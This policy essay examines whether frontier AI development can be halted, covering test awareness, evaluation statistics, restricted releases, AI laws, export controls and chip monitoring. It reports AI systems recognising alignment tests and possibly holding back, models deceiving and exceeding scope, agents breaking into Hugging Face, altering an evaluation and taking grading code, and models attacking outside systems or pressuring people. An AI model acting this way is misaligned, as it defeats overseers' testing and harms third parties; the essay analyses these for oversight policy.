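Testing also relies on a model behaving the same way when it is not being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of tests.

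A model that suspects a test may still behave well for other reasons, just as a careful employee who wonders whether an odd email is a security drill may still handle it honestly. But given the 96% figure, testers can no longer assume that good behaviour in a test will continue outside it. The small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took far fewer forbidden shortcuts after reading one line about a benchmark suggests that the difference in behaviour can be large.

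If a model can recognise tests, this casts doubt on reassuring results much more than on alarming ones. Astra's working attack on a browser is convincing evidence of its ability even if it recognised the test, because it could not have faked a working attack. Astra never tried to cheat in OpenAI's tests, but this is weaker evidence that it would not cheat elsewhere, because a model that recognised the trap could have held back.

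A model might also fail a capability test on purpose, which would make a dangerous ability look absent. Testers can look for this by reading the model's written reasoning or by training it to do its best on the task. AISI's findings suggest that reading the reasoning will become less reliable.

### What a flag or a pass justifies

When dangerous models are rare, even a good test leaves a lot of doubt about whether a flagged model is dangerous. Suppose that 5% of models are dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. The test flags 45 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so 45 of the 140 flagged models, or about 32%, are dangerous. It clears 5 dangerous models and 855 safe ones, so 5 of the 860 cleared models, or about 0.6%, are dangerous.

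If only 32% of flagged models are dangerous, a permanent ban would usually be a mistake. Withholding release, restricting the model's permissions and testing it again would be easier to defend. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were independent, 81% of models that failed both would be dangerous, which could justify halting work on similar models. But if a model can recognise both tests, their results will probably be wrong in the same way.

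Whether 0.6% is low enough depends on how much harm a dangerous model would do. If a delay would prevent all of the harm, delaying a flagged model is worthwhile when the harm would be more than about 3 times the cost of the delay. For a cleared model, the harm would have to be at least 172 times the cost. A delay costing $1 billion is therefore not worthwhile to prevent $10 billion of fraud by a cleared model, but it is worthwhile to prevent $200 billion of harm, which would fall within OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If developers released 40 cleared models in a year, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be about 21%, so passing this test isn't enough when the harm would be irreparable.

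All of these figures depend on inputs that nobody knows. The table keeps the rate of false alarms at 10% and varies the others.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Share of those the test catches | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 90% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 90% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 30% | 14% | 3.9% |
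| 5% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The last two rows show what could happen if dangerous models recognised the test and behaved well during it. If the test catches only 30% of them, a cleared model is almost seven times as likely to be dangerous as before. If it catches 10%, it flags safe and dangerous models equally often, so passing it is no evidence that a model is safe.

### Finding out how good the tests are

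Researchers could directly measure how often testers catch dangerous models. They could train some models to have a hidden dangerous ability or habit, mix them with ordinary ones, and ask testers who don't know which is which to find them. With about 100 of these dangerous models, they could estimate a catch rate near 90% to within about 6 percentage points. This would be affordable with small models but extremely expensive with frontier ones.

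Comparing tests with real use would show how much test awareness affects results. If monitored agents broke rules about as often in ordinary work as in tests, developers could trust a passed test more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor such figures from inside the company. If several companies reported these figures in the same way, a regulator would not have to rely on one redacted assessment of one developer.

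The hardest part is forecasting. A regulator would need to know roughly what a finished model could do in order to refuse a training run before it starts. In response to OpenAI's chart, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Developers could record the loss and dangerous abilities they expect before each run, and let outsiders score these predictions afterwards. If the predictions became accurate, a halt aimed at particular runs would be much easier to justify. Otherwise, governments would have to choose between stopping many safe runs and discovering some dangerous models only after they exist.

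## Does withholding a model contain the danger?

A developer that discovers a danger only after training a model can still keep the model from people who would misuse it. It can do this in four ways, which companies often combine.

| Form of withholding | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Only the developer | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Restricted access | Approved outsiders | Claude Mythos Preview |
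| Blocked abilities | Anyone, except for the riskiest tasks | GPT-6 Astra |
| Delay | Anyone, after a wait | GPT-2 |

In February 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model that could write a few convincing paragraphs. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so it published a small version first and larger ones in stages. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full model that they had trained with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The danger was evidently smaller than OpenAI had feared, but the delay would have held off even a serious danger for only about six months.

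### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely", and thought the damage to economies and national security could be severe. It restricted access to give defenders a head start, and did not suggest that this would contain the danger permanently.

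Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. According to Fortune (2026), the partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. Roughly 40 more organisations that maintain critical software could use the preview to scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and did not plan to make the preview generally available. It reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, by 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that it was adding about 150 organisations.

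In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme for security professionals and created three levels of access, which the Korean news site iNews24 (2026) describes in *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대*. The first level covers defensive work such as analysing flaws, and is open to companies, public bodies and universities. The second also allows simulated attacks. The third is for a few organisations that test the protections of power grids, air travel, telephone networks and transfers between banks.

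Anthropic sells everyone else a version called Claude Fable, with safeguards that block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are the same underlying model. So within seven months Anthropic had moved from restricting a whole model to restricting some of its uses.

### Astra's blocked abilities

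OpenAI took this second approach with Astra from the start, because it feared both criminal misuse and harmful actions by the model itself. At the September launch, it gave Astra first to organisations in Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders, and promised paying customers access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the public version refuses to write code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw, and that business customers can't use it until an administrator switches it on.

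A small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. On 5 November, OpenAI went further by releasing GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reports that only selected customers in the Daybreak tier for offensive testing could use it at first, and that their requests had to come from approved networks by default. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, but Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised. In a test designed to elicit attacks on surrounding systems, it attacked them in 0.07% of runs when given no safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

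### The model that didn't meet the bar

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw high levels of deception in the model and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported what it had done.

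Vetting users would not have made this behaviour safe, so withholding the model was sensible. It was probably also expensive, since OpenAI gave up a flagship model weeks before its launch.

OpenAI still released the smaller models in the same series, GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after confirming the decision. Customers who had expected a better Astra in October waited two and a half to seven weeks longer.

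*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding tool, substantially reduce these omissions. Poor reporting was one reason OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so that problem may be only partly solved. Because these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra rather than the cancelled model, it is hard to tell how much the delay achieved.

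### Harm from inside the company

Withholding keeps a model from outsiders, but the developer's own tests can still cause harm. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. OpenAI later disclosed that on 19 July five agents had also run commands on its research computers, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code.

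OpenAI paused some training in response. Fifteen state attorneys general ordered it to preserve evidence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. In each, Claude models broke into real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Their instructions described the test as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide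 their actions.

Approved testers can have the same problem. According to a news report on an American congressman's website (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026), an Anthropic Mythos model created fake online identities during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute and used them to press people to approve malicious changes to an open-source project. The report also says that a Meta model still in development hacked an outside system because an independent testing company had misconfigured its test.

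OpenAI later concluded that its normal safeguards, which were off during the test, would probably have stopped the Hugging Face break-in. If so, customers were using a safer version of GPT-5.6 Sol than OpenAI's testers. A company that withholds a model for safety therefore also has to limit what the model can do inside the company, or the most dangerous version may keep running there.

### Stolen weights

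Restricting access to a model fails if its weights leak. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

Anthropic and OpenAI run Mythos and GPT-6 Cyber on computers they control. Approved customers send requests and receive answers but never get the weights, so they can't leak them. A criminal who takes over a customer's account can misuse the model until the company closes the account. A stolen password is also less useful if the company accepts requests only from approved networks.

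Withholding a model leaves its weights on the company's own computers, where hackers or dishonest employees could still steal them. OpenAI added encryption and other protections for Astra's weights in August, but RAND's assessment that nobody can yet stop the most capable state hackers applies equally to withheld and released models. Withholding may make theft more attractive, because a foreign intelligence service that can't buy access to a model has more reason to steal it.

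Stronger security at one company also does nothing to stop another from building a similar model.

### How long before others catch up

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Its November 2024 study had put the lag at about a year. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and in January 2026 Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

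Suppose open models lag closed ones by seven months. Seven months after a closed model first gains a dangerous ability, anyone can download a model with a similar ability and remove its safeguards. Withholding the closed model for another year then does little to stop attackers, because they can use the open one. The lag is therefore roughly the longest that withholding can delay them, and the delay could be shorter if someone steals the closed model or a less careful competitor releases a similar one.

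These estimates are averages over many kinds of task, so the lag in finding software flaws could be longer or shorter. They also predate Mythos. Nick Mo, the head of a security company, told Muncaster in August that open-weight models already had similar abilities, but he sells security products and gave no test results. Withholding might lengthen the lag a little, because developers often train models on the answers of stronger ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this with Claude. They couldn't do the same with a model that only vetted customers can use.

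If defenders have to wait for access, they get less time than the full lag. This table shows how long each group could use Mythos before an open-weight model caught up with the preview.

| Group | Earliest access | 3-month lag | 7-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | 7 April | 3 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| Organisations added in June | 2 June | 1 month | 5 months | 10 months |
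| New applicants in October | 6 October | None | 1 month | 6 months |

Widening access slowly is safer in one way, because each new organisation is another possible source of misuse. But if the shortest estimate of the head start was right for cybersecurity, the head start had ended three months before Anthropic opened the wider programme.

### Whether defenders used the time

By Anthropic's count, Glasswing's partners found more than 129,000 flaws between April and July, of which 33,000 were high-risk. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. On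 those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4%.

The 4% is not a good measure of failure. A maintainer may fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger, and a company that scans its own private software may have no reason to list its repairs there. The percentage also falls when reports grow faster than fixes. If maintainers fix 100 flaws a month while monthly reports rise from 200 to 2,000, the share fixed drops from 50% to 5%, although people are as well protected as before.

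VulnCheck's criticism is still persuasive, because the head start was meant for fixing flaws before attackers could find them. Anthropic broadly agrees. When it launched its Cyber Mission on 8 October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had not "yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" and that open-source maintainers and infrastructure operators lacked resources. The experts in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also think the real bottleneck is fixing flaws.

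Well-staffed projects can keep up better. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. Mozilla had shipped fixes for many of them by the model's launch. A volunteer who maintains a small software library can't fix flaws at that rate. A published fix also protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was.

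A more useful count would be how many of the unfixed flaws an open-weight model can now find. If the best one found 50 of the 4,866, defenders would still have time, but if it found 4,000, they would have lost their head start with most of the work still to do. Security companies could repeat this test each time somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model.

Withholding a model for longer would help only if maintainers could use the extra time. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free scans with its strongest models, and it reports flaws and proposes patches. Small projects get the results of a restricted model without getting the model itself, which largely avoids the choice between security and access. Paying people to review and test the patches would probably help more than withholding the model for another few months.

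### Who gets access, and who decides

By August, frontier models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A month later, OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra would keep some government agencies and businesses from strengthening their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company also warned that the safeguards might stop long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through a customer's own software stops.

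Approved access solves this for the people who get it. Large security teams can complete an application and explain their work, but a student or an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. OpenAI began giving early access to individual security researchers in November, two months after Astra's launch. Researchers who want to study how a withheld model misbehaves also depend for access on its developer, which has an obvious interest in the results.

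So far the companies mostly choose the approved users themselves. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all early Glasswing partners, have also invested in Anthropic. Early access gave them months to secure their products with a tool that smaller competitors couldn't buy. Their investments don't prove favouritism, since billions of people rely on their software and a sensible outsider might have chosen them too.

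Anthropic now vets new applicants for its highest level of access together with the American government. This means a private company no longer makes the decision alone, and the government may know about threats that Anthropic doesn't. But a foreign electricity company that wants this access to test its defences now needs approval from Washington as well as from an American company. Its government might reasonably object, particularly if the United States could use the same model to look for weaknesses abroad.

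Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would make the choice of who gets access fairer without opening the model to everyone. The companies could also say in advance what would end each restriction. For instance, a restriction could end once a freely available model can find most of the same flaws, because keeping the better model from ordinary defenders would then mainly help attackers.

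## Can an order to stop be enforced?

An order to stop is easy to enforce when the people it applies to agree with it. It is harder to enforce if a company expects to lose its lead by stopping, and harder still if a foreign government is running the project. The order could come from a company's own board, a regulator or another country, and their powers differ greatly.

### Inside the company

At most AI companies, the chief executive can overrule anyone who wants to hold back a model, and only the board can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI has also made a commitment to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with them that the board's Safety and Security Committee could require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the company's own thresholds would allow it. OpenAI can rewrite its *Preparedness Framework* whenever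 it likes, but it would have to answer to both states if it dropped this commitment. The commitment expressly mentions halting releases, but not training runs.

Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect a majority of the directors. Directors can replace a chief executive who ignores them, so the trust has real power, but using it takes time. A large enough majority of shareholders can, however, change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he can replace directors who try to overrule him.

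A board may also have less power in practice than on paper. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. A board that tried to stop a particular model would probably face similar pressure from employees and investors, although OpenAI's board had not been trying to do that.

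Whistleblowers can alert someone with the power to stop a project. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees who criticised the company could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped this term in May 2024, after journalists revealed it. California's SB 53 now protects employees who report a catastrophic danger, although its main protections cover only people whose job includes assessing or managing such risks. Since August 2026, EU law has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

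SB 53 also makes it slightly harder for a company to ignore its own policy, because California can fine a large developer that breaks its published safety framework. But the developer may legally rewrite the framework, even to drop a promise to stop, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### What the laws can order

None of the main laws gives an official a clear power to stop a training run.

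| Instrument | Stop training | Stop a release | Recall a model | Fines and information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No express power | Yes | Yes | Both |
| EU code of practice | The company must stop if it judges the risk unacceptable | Same | Same | Through the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | No | Both |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No | No | Both |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Not directly | For foreign users | In effect, if the company hosts the model | Penalties for exporting without a licence |
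| US executive order of June 2026 | No | Only by request | No | Voluntary early access |
| State lawsuit | Only if a court orders it | Same | Same | Evidence and money, through the court |

The AI Act provides the clearest power over a finished model. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a company restrict sales of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

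The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and demand safeguards if it finds a serious systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the procedure, which took effect on 10 August 2026. Companies must give evaluators technical access. Before the Commission fines a company, the company may see its file and reply in writing to its preliminary findings. These rights protect companies from arbitrary penalties, but a contested case will probably take much longer than developing a new version of the model.

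The code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closest to covering training. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, reassess the model and, where necessary, withhold or recall it. This turns an if-then commitment into something a regulator can examine, but each company writes and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

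SB 53 mostly requires companies to provide information. Large developers must publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation, or 0.002% of the same company's $50 billion in sales.

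The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone, and deception by a model counts only in certain circumstances. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company could argue that this law did not require it to report the break-in.

New York came closer to creating a power to stop a release. The legislature's original RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

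On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If California wins, other developers will have a stronger reason to secure their tests, and a court could order OpenAI to change its practices. But the state sued about four months after the attack, and by then OpenAI had paused and resumed training twice.

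### The Commission's first cases

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and the summer's break-ins are the first test of those powers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

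On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers think this prevents the Commission from acting on the break-ins, because they happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the companies had meant to keep their agents in closed environments, so an accidental escape may not count as such a test.

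OpenAI's case for the exemption may be weaker, because some of its agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it began selling around the time of the break-in. If the exemption applies, the Commission could do little under this Act about a model that attacks a hospital during a test, although it could recall one that did so while working for a customer.

The AI Office also has limited staff. Only 40 of its 140 employees work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Office can appoint outside experts to evaluate models, and a scientific panel advises it. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on models escaping control, according to the European Commission.

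### How Washington switched off Fable 5

The American government had no comparable law, yet it forced two models off the market in less than five hours. Anthropic had released both on 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 to only a few Project Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, as it explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026) was running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The script received its last reply at 9:57 p.m. and an error message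 about a minute later.

The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House.

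Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration. If so, the order did little to keep this ability from foreign spies, who could use another model. The government may have worried that the same weakness would expose more dangerous abilities, but it published no analysis that would let outsiders judge.

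Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came back in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong people (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). Fable 5 returned the next day.

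By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. It had also promised to:

- give officials early access to models that greatly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- tell the government quickly about serious ways around those safeguards
- provide staff and computing power for joint testing and research
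- work on a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases, but Axios found it unclear exactly how Anthropic had resolved the original concerns. The next company to receive such a letter therefore can't learn from this case what it would have to do.

### Licensing without a licensing law

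The government used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), the Commerce Department has fairly often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but it had never issued one this broad.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

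Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and in opinions published since 2009 it had advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. The rule on military intelligence also names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The department lifted the controls within three weeks, so this case may never settle whether the grounds were valid.

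A clearer licensing law could also face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, which the American constitution protects, but that any licensing system should include safeguards for speech anyway. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that make people get permission before they publish. This matters most for open-weight models, because publishing the weights looks more like speech than renting out access does.

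Many critics call the result licensing without a law that authorises it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the criticism that the government had created "the worst version" of licensing, applied arbitrarily and only after a release. Some critics also suspected the government of taking revenge on Anthropic, which had been fighting the Pentagon since February over its designation as a "supply chain risk", after a dispute about how the armed forces could use Claude.

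Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, so the government imposed this requirement with less scrutiny than it would use to grant an exception to it.

Few of the critics object to the power itself. Amodei's proposals include it, and Anthropic objected that this order did not follow a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) accepts that the June order may have been legitimate and calls for Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court.

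The order had two large gaps as a way to stop AI development. Anthropic could keep training its next model, although the ban on foreign employees handling current models would have slowed that work if it had lasted. The order also worked quickly only because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so a letter sent on the Friday could not have recalled weights that a company had published on the Tuesday.

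### A voluntary framework that outsiders can't read

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It asked federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before release and help choose "trusted partners" to receive them early. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. According to Just Security, the president could not have imposed licensing by executive order without authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress.

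The first major test came on 26 June, when OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it instead gave the models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The request delayed general release by about two weeks, without any official needing to use a legal power.

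OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, had predicted that the voluntary programme would become compulsory in practice, and presented the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof.

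In July the government also began deciding which companies and agencies could use the newest models first, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) attributes this account to two people familiar with the matter. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

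The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it. Keeping parts of a security test secret can be justified, since attackers could learn from them. But a company can't prepare for thresholds it hasn't seen, and a court would struggle to judge whether officials had applied them fairly. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly approves its own party for early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses the other party.

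### Why large training runs are hard to hide

Most of these powers apply to finished models made by companies that obey the law. To stop a model from being trained, especially in another country, governments would need some control over chips.

Frontier training needs so many chips that it is hard to hide. Suppose a developer wants to do 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking.

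| Chips | Time needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 23 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 7.6 months | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 1.4 megawatts |

The largest of these sites would use as much electricity as more than 100,000 American homes. It would need a large grid connection or its own generators, and satellites could see the buildings and cooling equipment. The smallest would fit inside an ordinary office building, but its model would be badly out of date by the time training finished. Newer chips do more work per watt, so these sites will shrink, although developers have so far used the extra efficiency to train larger models.

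### Registers, inspections and reports from cloud companies

A chip register would work somewhat like a vehicle register. The factory would give each chip a number, and every seller would record the new owner and location. Only a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so registering new ones would be fairly easy. Finding the millions already sold would be much harder, particularly smuggled ones with no paperwork. Barnett suggests that future chips could also report their location and stop working if someone disabled this feature.

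Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose a data centre has registered 50,000 chips and its owner has secretly moved 500 of them elsewhere. An inspector who asks to see 300 of the registered chips, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner has moved only 50, the chance falls to 26%.

Whether that is good enough depends on the limit being enforced. The 500 missing H100s would take almost 13 years to do 10²⁶ operations, but only 46 days to do 10²⁴, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Under a stricter limit, a smaller number of missing chips matters, and inspectors have to visit more often.

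Inspectors also need to know what the remaining chips are doing. During pre-training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the same model, whereas chips answering users' questions can work in small separate groups. A monitor could look for this difference in network traffic without reading anyone's data. Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction, because a model in training spends much of its time producing answers. Barnett says monitoring devices still have to progress beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. If countries don't trust the devices, they could disclose everything their chips are doing. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm this, but the chips would then be unavailable for ordinary uses too.

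Cloud companies, which rent out chips, could report their largest customers. They already know who pays, how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so they can estimate the most computing a customer could have done. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models, but had not finished the rule when President Biden left office.

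These reports are only useful if somebody combines them. Suppose the law requires companies that rent out chips to report any customer who uses more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A customer who rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days can perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the customer rents 4,000 from each of five companies instead, each company sees only about 10²⁵ and doesn't have to report it. An agency would need a lower threshold for reporting than for stopping a run, and a way to recognise one customer behind several company names.

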